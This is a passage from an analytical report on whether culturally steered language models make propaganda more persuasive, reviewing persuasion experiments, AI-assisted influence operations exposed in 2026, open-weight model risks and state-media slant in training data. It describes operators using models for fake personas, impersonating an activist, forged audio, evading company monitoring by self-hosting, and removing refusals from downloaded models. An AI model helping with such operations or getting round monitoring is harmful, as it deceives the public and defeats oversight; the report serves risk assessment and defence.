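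The assistant had more influence when people discussed the topic on purpose. In a side experiment, the researchers paid participants to talk with it about social media and gave some of them a version that presented social media more favourably. That version moved their views by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

Together, these experiments give reason for serious concern about a slanted assistant mainly when users raise the relevant topic themselves, as when a family asks a hospital assistant how much risk a parent should take. Values such as caution or respect for elders could also affect advice on many subjects, whereas basic income is relevant to only a few. Neither experiment tested a slant toward such values, but they show that a deployer can make an assistant persuasive with a prompt alone.

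### Why the results conflict

| Experiment | Tailored to | Compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues | One trait, using people's reactions | Best single advertisement | Opinion | 70% more effective |
| Simchon and colleagues | Personality | Mismatched advertisement | Rating | Small gain |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics and politics | Generic message | Opinion | No clear gain |
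| Argyle and colleagues | Answers to a survey | Generic message | Opinion | No clear gain |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions and reasons, sometimes demographics | Same methods without personal data | Opinion | 0.43 points |

Much of the conflict between the experiments comes from differences in what they compared and measured. Matched messages show gains more often when they are compared with mismatched ones, or when people only rate how persuasive a message seems. The gains are small or absent when the comparison is a good generic message and the outcome is people's actual opinions. Simchon and colleagues cite a correlation of .41 between ratings of persuasiveness and people's attitudes or intentions. Ratings are therefore informative, but a message can be rated more persuasive without changing many minds.

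Tappin and colleagues are the exception, because they found a substantial gain even with a demanding comparison. However, they chose among advertisements whose effects they had measured, whereas a language model with a value profile has to predict which argument will work. Their result therefore supports testing messages on people more than using value profiles.

The trait also matters. Personality, party and moral values are different things, and a result for one may not hold for another. A national profile is a special case because it describes a group whose members differ widely. Suppose that a message fitted to the profile moves readers who share its values by 7.0 points, which is an invented and fairly generous figure. It moves the others by 3.1, as the wrongly tailored messages of Hackenburg and Margetts did, while a generic message moves everyone by 6.2. The fitted message does better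 overall only if

share who fit × 7.0 + share who don't × 3.1 > 6.2

This requires about 80% of readers to fit the profile. Three in ten Czechs say that God is not at all important in their lives, so a message written for a more religious average would fit too few of them.

Tailoring may also suit some aims better than others. LSE Impact Blog (2025) describes how opponents of climate policy could show each person only the measures they dislike, to reduce support for the whole package. Supporters can't do the reverse as easily, but they do well with broad appeals that most people like. The opponents' tactic requires data about individuals, which national averages don't provide.

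### How far the evidence reaches beyond rich Western countries

All the political experiments with language models in the table took place in the United States or Britain. Lin and colleagues (2025), whose work Chen and colleagues discuss, tested chatbots during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. But the models' defaults fit the values of these countries comparatively well too.

An older paper, *The influence of affective and cognitive appeals on persuasion outcomes*, combines 133 samples from 22 countries, totaling 29,338 people. Appeals to emotion worked better than appeals to beliefs in collectivist societies, which put more weight on the group, and about equally well in individualist societies. The advice to rely on facts, which is based mostly on British participants, may therefore suit other audiences less.

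When GPT-4 writes a generic message, with no value profile, its defaults are close to what many Americans value. For readers in Jordan or Nigeria, the same defaults might produce something more like a mismatched message. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, the gap between generic and wrongly tailored messages was 3.1 points, so correcting a bad mismatch could increase persuasion much more than refining a good match. Human writers also misjudge their readers. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, argues that campaign staff confuse what appeals to them with what appeals to voters unlike themselves. A foreign propaganda team is likely to be even worse at judging what appeals to its audience.

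This is the best case for cultural steering as a tool of persuasion, but a prompt that names the country and describes its concerns might correct most of the mismatch. Experiments would have to show that steering corrects more of it, and the likely difference is small enough to make them expensive. For a standard experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

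16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25, detecting a difference of 1 point takes about 10,000 people per group, and detecting a difference of 0.43 points takes about 54,000. Measuring opinions both before and after the message reduces these numbers, by about two thirds if the two measurements have a correlation of 0.8. Even so, an experiment with a few hundred people in one country could detect a gain from tailoring only if it were far larger than any gain over a good generic message in the British and American experiments with language models.

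## What AI has changed in real influence operations

The influence operations exposed up to late 2026 leave little doubt that AI has made propaganda cheaper to produce. There is much less evidence that it has brought propagandists a larger audience, and hardly any on whether it has changed more minds. Reaching people is harder in a real operation than in an experiment, where researchers make sure that participants see the message. Real operators have to find readers, usually through accounts and websites that people have no reason to trust.

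### More output, but not better

Goldstein and colleagues predicted in 2023 that language models would make influence campaigns larger and their messages more persuasive. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report from the research company Graphika, compared such predictions with nine operations, eight of them aligned with Russia or China. The operations were producing content faster and on a larger scale than before, as predicted, but the quality was still low.

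CopyCop, a Russian operation that uses language models to rewrite and translate articles from mainstream media, set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Its operators sometimes published the prompt along with the article. Another network, very likely run from China, used AI to summarise and translate articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN for 11 websites that hid the articles' source, but some of the images still carried CGTN's logo. Better modelling of French or Vietnamese values would not have prevented either mistake.

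Sadek and Fulde-Hardy conclude from public engagement figures that these operations reached few real people, but such figures can be hard to interpret. Shadow Play, a pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels, received 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, yet some of its videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. Many of the views may also have been fake, or real people may have watched without commenting. Similarly, CopyCop's posts received minimal engagement, but a French government agency reported that the operation had achieved very high visibility.

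By November 2025, Graphika had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign as sophisticated as the one the GoLaxy documents describe.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

Most reports on AI propaganda have no baseline showing what the same operators would have produced without AI. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) describes an operation that began using AI partway through, so its earlier articles provide that baseline. DC Weekly was a fake American news site with invented journalists, run as part of a Russian operation. Until September 2023 it copied articles almost word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. It then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The switch can be dated to 20 September, when the copied wording disappeared and one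 article carried a notice that GPT-3 had generated it.

Wack and colleagues downloaded a nearly complete record of the site and analysed the 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the earlier period. They left out the two months just before the switch because output had slumped then, and including them would have made the increase look larger. The researchers can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as the number of staff.

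The articles also covered a wider range of topics. On a measure of how widely each article spread over 28 topics, the average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This is probably in part because the operators no longer needed sources that already shared their slant, since the model could add it. Notes that the model left in some articles reveal parts of the instructions. One described a cynical tone toward NATO and the US government, and another described a preference for Republicans over Democrats. The operators were therefore already using an ordinary prompt to adapt news to a particular political audience.

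To test whether the articles had become more persuasive, Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults ten articles from each period about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Articles from both periods increased agreement with their main claims. The older, copied articles increased it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods, with a difference of 1.2 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The reported p-value implies a confidence interval from about −2 to 5 points, so the experiment could have detected a serious loss of credibility but not a change of one or two points.

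The older articles were a demanding comparison for the model because many came from people who write for this kind of American reader for a living. By copying them, the operators benefited from those writers' local knowledge. GPT-3, a weak model by current standards, roughly matched that writing. It let the site publish far more articles, with a wider range, but there is no sign that it made each article more persuasive.

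Wack and colleagues think the routine articles mainly served to make DC Weekly look like a real newspaper, so that its operators could plant more than a dozen invented stories there. The added volume may therefore not have been what made the site useful to them. One of the invented stories claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. The survey used a random selection of war articles, so it doesn't show how persuasive stories like this one were.

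### The operations exposed in 2026

The most detailed recent accounts come from the companies whose models the operators used. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes nine influence operations. OpenAI published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) in June, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) in August, and an October report on false fronts.

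Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far content spreads. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* explains that a 1 means the content stayed within one community or platform. A 2 means it spread to several communities on one platform, or within one community across several platforms. A 6 means it triggered a policy response or concrete action such as violence. None of the first five operations OpenAI exposed, in 2024, scored above 2.

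Anthropic describes the first nine operations in this table, and OpenAI the last four.

| Operation | Main use of the model | How content was fitted to the audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency, six continents | Rewriting news for about 70 fake news sites | Political slant chosen for each country | 2 |
| Turkish technology firm, Malaysia | Building software to run about 1,000 fake accounts | Census and voter data for each constituency | 2 |
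| Russian state media, several regions | Writing and editing articles and broadcast text | Translation and local framing, directed by media staff | None given |
| Russian-run radio, Central African Republic | Scripts, posts, staff contracts and staff assessments | Written to pass as local journalism | 4 |
| Three Iranian state institutions | Campaign plans, manuals, personas and posts | Versions in six languages | 3 |
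| Iranian opposition in exile | Impersonating an activist, profiling his contacts | Copied from the activist's own posts | 2 |
| One person in Bangladesh | Invented headlines and stories for videos | Simple Bengali for rural viewers | 3 |
| One marketer in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts | Domestic operator supplied the messages | 1 |
| Operator linked to UAE officials | Briefings, personal files and testimony for the UN | Written to sound like independent local witnesses | 3 |
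| Two China-linked groups, mainly the US | Short comments and cartoons | American personas and local news topics | 1 |
| Russian fake institute, Western countries | Posts promoting its website | Instructions to hide signs of Russian | 3 (low end) |
| Russian front organisation, Latin America | Internal reports, forged documents, audio scripts | Local employees | 5 |
| Iranian fake journalists | Editing articles and pitches to editors | Editing for international outlets | 4 |

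#### Translation, slant and finer targeting

Many of these operators went beyond translation and adapted content, usually with simple instructions. The French agency, LKM Company, had Claude rewrite real news stories for a chosen country and political angle, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. Its sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of the articles drew little visible response. The adapted tone didn't hide the coordination from Anthropic, which noticed that the sites had published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

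Operators with more ambitious targeting used much more detailed data than a national value profile contains. The firm behind the Malaysian accounts, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, loaded census figures and millions of voter records into its system, which covered all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The aim was to exploit tensions over race, religion and royalty. The firm's software recorded millions of views and likes for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the figures, and the system was designed to produce artificial views.

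The Iranian exile operation came closest to what the GoLaxy documents describe. Its operators, whom Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy the writing style. The agent held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently didn't know an AI was involved. It also drew on about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. As of late 2026, Graphika's finding that no such campaign had been seen needs some qualification, although Anthropic found no evidence that this one spread beyond its own network.

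This case also bears on whether steering would help keep a fake persona in character. The operators used writing samples and files of standing instructions that the agent could consult in every session. They evidently found this good enough for live conversations, though Anthropic doesn't report how often the contacts became suspicious. A value profile of the average Iranian would have given the agent much less information about how this particular activist writes and thinks.

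The China-linked groups tried to fit in by choosing a complaint many Americans already shared. Their American personas blamed data centres for rising electricity prices, using reporting from a regional newspaper. Even so, most of the posts received little or no engagement.

Neither company describes an operator using survey-based value profiles or activation steering. The lack of activation steering cases is weak evidence, because customers of Claude or ChatGPT can't change the model's activations. The lack of cases with written profiles is stronger evidence, because any of these operators could have pasted one into a prompt.

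### What operators were short of

Labour was one obvious constraint on influence operations before language models. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people in 2016 to publish almost 1,000 items a week at its peak. DC Weekly averaged about 650 articles a week over the eight months studied, most of them copied or machine-written. In Bangladesh, one person with 29 Claude accounts generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. Anyone who can use an ordinary chatbot no longer lacks writers, so steering does nothing more to relieve the labour constraint.

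Fluent language is also now easy to produce, though some operators still don't use the tools they have. The Russian fake institute, called the International Burke Institute, published an article about Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", and Germans call that coalition the traffic-light coalition, but "Svetofor coalition" makes no sense in English. OpenAI found that its models had not written the article. Asking ChatGPT to correct the English would probably have removed the mistake.

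#### Local knowledge

The highest-rated operation got its local knowledge from people. Russian operators, whom OpenAI named "Dark Clark", ran a supposed think tank in Latin America called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the center recruited local researchers who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and that these researchers produced much of its published material. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with its models.

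They did use ChatGPT for some forged documents and audio scripts. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a fake recording released during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this. The recording exploited a fear specific to one city in one week, which no survey of national values would have suggested.

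#### Credible names and existing outlets

Several operations relied on other people's reputations because they had none of their own. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the Burke Institute had published under experts' names and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some credited to the wrong author. At least three of the listed experts had worked for the Council on Foreign Relations, and none of them had heard of the institute, according to the council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. The institute's accounts still had few subscribers, while the Telegram channels linked to the operation generally had 10,000 to 20,000 each.

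In the Iranian operation, the same people used the same chatbot for two kinds of distribution, which allows an unusually direct comparison. They invented seven journalists and pitched articles to real publications, and about a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of them. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. The difference came from the publications' existing audiences at least as much as from the writing. However, many of those followers may not have read the articles, and Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments.

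Other operators paid for distribution or already owned it. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that translated articles into Spanish and placed some of them on Latin American news sites as sponsored content. In the Central African Republic, the Russian-speaking operator could broadcast every day on Radio Lengo Songo, which the Wagner mercenary group had reportedly created and funded in 2017. Claude wrote scripts for the station but could not have provided the means to broadcast them. The operator also got material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training programme for journalists in exchange for airtime.

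Anthropic found that content reached the largest real audiences when state media distributed it through radio, satellite and global television. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, made the same point in 2024. According to LAist, he said AI helped operators produce more content and translate it, but did not help with their main difficulty of getting it in front of people in a credible way.

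State broadcasters are therefore the most likely of these operators to benefit from better cultural fit, because they already have an audience. But they can also afford to hire people who know that audience. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova wrote the Moldovan material with Claude, and a presenter at Sputnik's Spanish-language service supervised the Latin American material.

#### Attention

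Even content that appears in people's feeds competes with everything else there. The best evidence comes from the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, before language models could write propaganda. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the election campaign and matched each person's answers to the posts in their feed.

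In the last month of the campaign, the average participant had about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts in their feed, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The most exposed 10% of participants accounted for 98% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and the typical participant had none. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the operation mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

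Just 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the posts that participants could have seen, and most exposure came through ordinary users who shared those posts with their followers. This is a reason to doubt that having many fake accounts, such as the thousand or so in Malaysia, makes an operation effective.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between how many Russian posts people had received and changes in their views. The estimated effect on the vote was 0.18 percentage points against Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 points in his favour.

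That rules out a large effect, but not a small one that could matter in a close election such as Wisconsin's, which Trump won by 0.77 points. For policy positions and perceived polarisation, the study could exclude effects above 0.2 standard deviations on 17 of 18 measures, but effects as large as those of many successful messages in experiments remain possible. The 1% of participants who received 70% of the Russian posts were about 15 people, so the results provide little evidence of how less partisan users would respond to heavy exposure. The study was observational, covered only Twitter, and could not measure indirect effects, such as damage to trust in the election once people learned of the operation.

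The 2016 operation had hundreds of writers and plenty of accounts, but it got little attention from people whose minds it might have changed. The operations exposed in 2026 more often lacked trusted outlets and distribution. Steering could at best add to an operation's local knowledge, which matters only once a message reaches readers who don't already agree with it.

### How the record could mislead

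An AI company can see what its own users ask for, but it can't follow the content once they post it somewhere else. Anthropic relies on public reporting, open-source research and data from other companies to learn what happened next. A platform sees the posts but usually not the prompts. An operator who runs an open-weight model privately, as activation steering requires, would not appear in the reports of either the AI company or the platform unless someone traced the posts.

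The operations that get caught may also be the careless ones. Investigators can easily spot a website that publishes its own prompts or 70 sites that post the same story within minutes. A small operation with good writing, few accounts and a patient operator might never appear in a report, and it might be more persuasive than any in the table. The two false-front operations from October suggest that this is possible. The earliest Iranian article that OpenAI found appeared in July 2025, about 15 months before the company exposed the operation.

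Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases for the reports and writes that they aren't typical, so the average misuse of its models is probably less impressive. It also banned some operators before they could build an audience, so their low ratings don't show how far they would have got if left alone. For both reasons, the average of the ratings in the table is not a good estimate of the expected reach of an AI-assisted campaign.

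High ratings also need careful interpretation. Dark Clark received a 5 because its false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. Those responses are good evidence that people noticed the claims, but they don't show how many believed them, and the denials may have introduced the claims to people who hadn't heard them. Conversely, a post without likes or comments may still have had an effect, because people can change their minds without leaving any visible trace.

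OpenAI wrote that its two October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier. The ratings can't show whether that help persuaded anyone. To find out, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after an operation and record what appeared in their feeds, as Eady and colleagues did. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports such data for any of the 2026 operations.

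## How downloadable models change the risk

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gains four things that a customer of Claude or ChatGPT lacks: access to the activations, freedom from the company's monitoring, a model that nobody can withdraw, and the ability to pass modified copies on to others. Only access to the activations is specific to steering. The other three would equally help a propagandist who writes ordinary prompts, so much of the risk from open weights would exist without steering.

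### What a closed service allows

Written profiles work on any service that accepts text. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation of OpenAI's models in which naming a nationality in the prompt brought later versions' answers closer to the survey results for 71% to 81% of countries, though it didn't remove the Western lean entirely.

The persona panel is a borderline case because it needs either a service that returns a score for each answer option or a user who can pay for enough repeated answers to estimate the scores. Customers of a closed service cannot use activation steering unless the company offers it.

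Someone who has the weights can use all three methods, but they can usually fine-tune the model too, and fine-tuning worked slightly better than vectors in the tests by Poole and Jahanbakhsh. Access to the activations therefore seems to add little to the risk.

### What a company can no longer do

A company that runs a model can read the prompts, notice that one customer is writing comments in the voices of fifty invented people, and close the account. It can't do this with a model that runs on someone else's machine. Investigators then have to work from the posts, websites and servers. Olejnik points out that an operator can replace a model in an afternoon, while servers and scheduling software are harder to change and so are more useful for tracing the operator.

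How much an operator gains by avoiding bans depends on how long it takes to recover from them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company bans an operator every three months and the operator needs one month to start again. The operator is then active for

3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75% of the time

A private model would raise this to 100%. But if its messages persuaded a fifth fewer readers, the operator's total effect would rise only from 75% to 80% of what uninterrupted use of the commercial model would achieve. Secrecy might matter more to the operator than the extra output, because a company that catches an operation can also expose it.

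A company can fix a fault in a closed model for all its users at once, or retire the model, but once people have downloaded a model's weights, their copies keep working. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

Old models also stay popular. *Guided Intelligence* (Colville, Yang and colleagues) found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave out dangerous information more readily than a newer Qwen3 model. Yet people downloaded the older model more than 9.5 million times in October and November 2025, compared with 1.29 million for the newer one. New steering methods work on old weights too, as DISCA did on Qwen2.5 in 2026. Developers therefore can't assess a model's risks using only the methods that exist when they release it.

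Finally, a steered version is easy to copy. In the smallest model that Dang and colleagues used, the changes to four layers amount to about 12,000 numbers, which at two bytes each fit in a file of about 25 kilobytes. This danger is not specific to steering vectors, because a written profile is even smaller and works with almost any model, while the file is useful only with the model it was built for.

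Open weights also let people copy and modify whole models. Developers built more than 2,800 new models on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in those same two months, according to Colville and colleagues. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove a downloaded model's refusals. For propaganda, the removal of refusals probably matters less than the loss of monitoring, since much of what operators ask for, such as a translation or a short opinion piece, looks harmless by itself.

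### Whether propaganda needs the best model

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models take to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. On its own index of general capability, the research group Epoch AI found that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026.

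Other tests show a wider gap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity as of October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for.

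None of these tests measures persuasion, but they suggest that the gap between open and closed models makes little difference to it. Even if the best open-weight models are ten months behind, they match closed models from about February 2026, which are newer than the chatbots that outperformed campaign videos in Chen and colleagues' August 2025 experiments.

The best open-weight models are hard to run, however. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Even if an operator compresses each weight to half a byte, the model takes up

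3,000 billion × 0.5 bytes = 1,500 gigabytes

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the large model's weights alone would fill 19 of them. Renting these at $3 an hour each would cost $57 an hour. A government or a commercial firm can afford this, but a lone operator would probably prefer to use a smaller model or pay a company to host the large one. Hosting would again allow a company to monitor its customers, and the company might not let them change the activations.

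A model with 8 billion weights needs about 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. It is probably somewhat less persuasive than a larger model, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that training with ten times as much computing power made models 1.6 percentage points more persuasive. This may not matter for routine propaganda. GPT-3 was good enough for DC Weekly, and the small models that Olejnik ran on a laptop stayed in character, though the experiment didn't test whether they persuaded anyone.

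A larger model does not necessarily fit a culture better, either. On the crash dilemmas used by Dao-Sy and colleagues, Phi-4, with 14 billion weights, had a distance of .454 from people's answers without any steering. Llama-3.3-70B, five times as large, had a distance of .668 even when steered with DISCA. An operator who cares about cultural fit might therefore gain more by trying several models than by steering the first one.

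### An operation that runs its own models

CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, is the clearest known case of an operator hosting its own models. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) attributes the sites to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, with support from a Russian think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The GRU reportedly helped pay for the servers that run the models.

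Several pieces of evidence suggest that CopyCop hosts its own models. A web address linked to Dougan displayed a login page for software that people often use to chat with privately hosted models. Dougan also told French media that the operation didn't rely on commercial services, and footage from the interview showed a script that starts a program for running models locally. Recorded Future thinks CopyCop probably uses one of two modified versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, based on Dougan's description, the popularity of these versions, and text in one article that gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. The identity of the model is much less certain than the fact that CopyCop hosts one.

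At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that "there are no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news". He also said that he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles with which to fine-tune Western models. He could have changed the models' activations instead, but he described fine-tuning them to repeat the Russian government's views. A profile of French or American values would not have done that. Dougan is only one operator, and most of the research on steering toward national values came later, but his case suggests that an operator may care more about spreading the sender's message than about matching the audience's values.

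Running a private model also has drawbacks. Recorded Future suspects that the modifications made CopyCop's model worse at following instructions. Several published articles contained the model's replies to its operators, including statements that the text they had supplied was unclear. But similar notes from GPT-3 appeared on DC Weekly, so such mistakes don't prove that a private model is worse. In both cases, the operators evidently published articles without reading them.

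CopyCop may not be the only case, since the Chinese influence firms that Ohlberg describes also use open-weight models. But that doesn't show how much of their foreign propaganda the firms produce with these models, or whether anyone steers the models.

### Why many operators stay on commercial services

Most of the AI-assisted operations exposed in 2026 used Claude or ChatGPT, even though their operators could have downloaded a model. Russian state media staff and three Iranian state institutions used Claude, and the Russian operators who spread false claims in Latin America used ChatGPT. Olejnik argues that AI companies' reports will miss serious actors because covert operators have good reason to avoid commercial services, but these cases show that some serious actors use them anyway.

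Operators probably use commercial services partly because they are convenient. A commercial service gives an operator a very good model in many languages without any hardware or technical staff. Many operators also want more than text. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe one pro-China network that made logos with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E and another that almost certainly made its news presenters with the video service Synthesia. Replacing all of these tools would take more work than replacing a chatbot.

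Bans may also be too minor a setback to make operators leave. The person in Bangladesh who produced false stories had 29 Claude accounts, so losing one would not have mattered much. Operators who write reports for a superior might not count exposure as a failure, because it shows that somebody noticed their work.

We can't tell from the known cases how many operators have moved to private models. Anthropic and OpenAI described 13 operations in the reports from 2026, while CopyCop is a single well-documented case of self-hosting. Suppose that companies catch half of the operations on their own services, but that investigators discover only one in twenty that run private models. These rates are invented, but with them the true numbers would be

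commercial services: 13 ÷ 0.5 = 26

private models: 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20

Depending on the rates, private models could be used in few operations or in most of them. The highest-rated operation in those reports used ChatGPT, so an operation can reach a large audience without leaving commercial services.

### Slant that comes with the model

Anyone who adapts a model starts with the slant it already has from its training data and its developer's rules. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, uses six studies to show that states can influence this slant without modifying the model directly.

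Researchers searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for passages matching news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. In some groups of documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched. Commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from this news 3% to 10% of the time, so their training data had probably included it.

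To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained the open-weight model Llama-2-13b on it. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. If the training had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect, according to Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), so the shift was not just due to more training in Chinese. But the same documents might have less effect when they are mixed into billions of others than when they come last in training.

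Commercial models showed the same pattern. Nine people compared answers to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions without knowing which language each answer was originally in. They rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also described governments more favourably in the local language where the country's media were less free. This result is a correlation. In *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, Hendrix (2026) reports that the researchers suspect a side effect of ordinary training rather than a deliberate attempt to influence the models.

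This kind of slant affects closed models too, so keeping weights private doesn't prevent it, but open weights let it spread into products with other names. In a report funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, Colville and colleagues tested Chinese models and products built on them from ten companies. None was completely free of what the Chinese government calls "information guidance", which includes refusing sensitive questions, presenting the government's position as fact and playing down criticism.

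One of the products was a model that Abeja, a Japanese company, had built on Qwen2.5. It once replied that it was "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government" when asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang. Another was NurAI, a Malaysian assistant designed to follow Islamic values and built on a DeepSeek model. NurAI gave a balanced answer to an English question about the history of Taiwan as "its own country", but when the testers misspelled "its" as "it's", it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China. It mentioned only positive points when asked in Malay or Indonesian about China's international reputation.

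Colville and colleagues usually asked each question three times and judged the answers themselves, so their tests show that the slant exists but not how often users encounter it. Estonia's foreign intelligence service similarly found that DeepSeek left out key information about Estonian security and added Chinese propaganda, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank.

NurAI is the closest real example so far of an assistant that fits its users' culture but has a slant they can't easily see. Its users might trust its answers about China more because its religious advice suits them, though nobody appears to have tested this. Steering it toward Malaysian survey averages probably wouldn't remove the slant, because a value profile covers topics such as religion and trust but not Taiwan or Xinjiang.

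Evaluators also need to test the version that people will use. Colville and colleagues found that the downloadable version of Kimi-K2-Thinking followed the Chinese government's narratives closely. The version on Moonshot's website, which could search the web, gave balanced answers to some of the same questions and stopped partway through answering others.

### What openness makes possible

Open weights also help the people cultural steering should serve. Developers have used Qwen models to build a chatbot for Ugandan languages and a Brazilian legal research service, and start-ups in Kenya and Nigeria have built products on Chinese models. Colville and colleagues report that the head of one Nigerian company told Bloomberg such models are flexible and cheap and help keep data under local control. The hospital assistant described by Dao-Sy and colleagues could run on the hospital's own computers,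 keeping families' medical details in the building. The DISCA team relied largely on free computing time from the website Kaggle, which would not have been enough to train a model for each country.

Outsiders can also examine an open-weight model much more thoroughly. Waight and colleagues could retrain one on state media and compare it with the original, which showed that state media changes a model's answers. With commercial models, they could only ask questions and compare the answers.

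One benefit of downloading a model is partial independence from the foreign company that made it. The Decoder notes that a provider can't change or shut down a model that someone else hosts. A Malaysian ministry that downloads DeepSeek therefore no longer depends on the company to keep the service running. But the company's choices still affect what the model says about China, unless the ministry has the money and expertise to find and correct them.

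Local control can serve a government more than its citizens. Colville and colleagues tested a model that a university in the United Arab Emirates had built on Qwen2.5. In English, the model described abuses in prisons that the country had run in Yemen, but in Arabic it called the same information unreliable.

### The marginal-risk test

The marginal-risk test is a way to weigh these benefits against the extra harm that a release makes possible. Evaluators estimate how much more harm people could do with the weights than with what they already have, including closed services, earlier open-weight models and human writers. They also consider how well existing defences would handle that extra harm. The test applies the idea of uplift to a release instead of a steering method. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used it in a 2024 report and advised the government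 to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them at that time.

AISI's recent comparisons provide one of the numbers required for the test, the lag between open-weight and closed models. If an open-weight model is four months behind, its release mostly gives people abilities they could already rent from a company, but they can now use them without supervision. For propaganda, even that change is small when a similar open-weight model is already available, because an operator who wants to avoid supervision can use the older one.

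The answer depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose each of ten releases lets an operator persuade 0.1 more readers in every 1,000 than the release before it (another invented number). Each looks negligible compared with its predecessor, but together they add 1 reader in 1,000. An assessor judging a single release should compare it with the models already available, while one judging a general policy on open weights must compare the outcome with a world in which developers had released none of the ten.

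Neither comparison isolates the effect of steering, because an operator who moves from ChatGPT to a steered Qwen model changes the model, the level of supervision and the method at once.

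## Estimating how many more people a steered campaign would persuade

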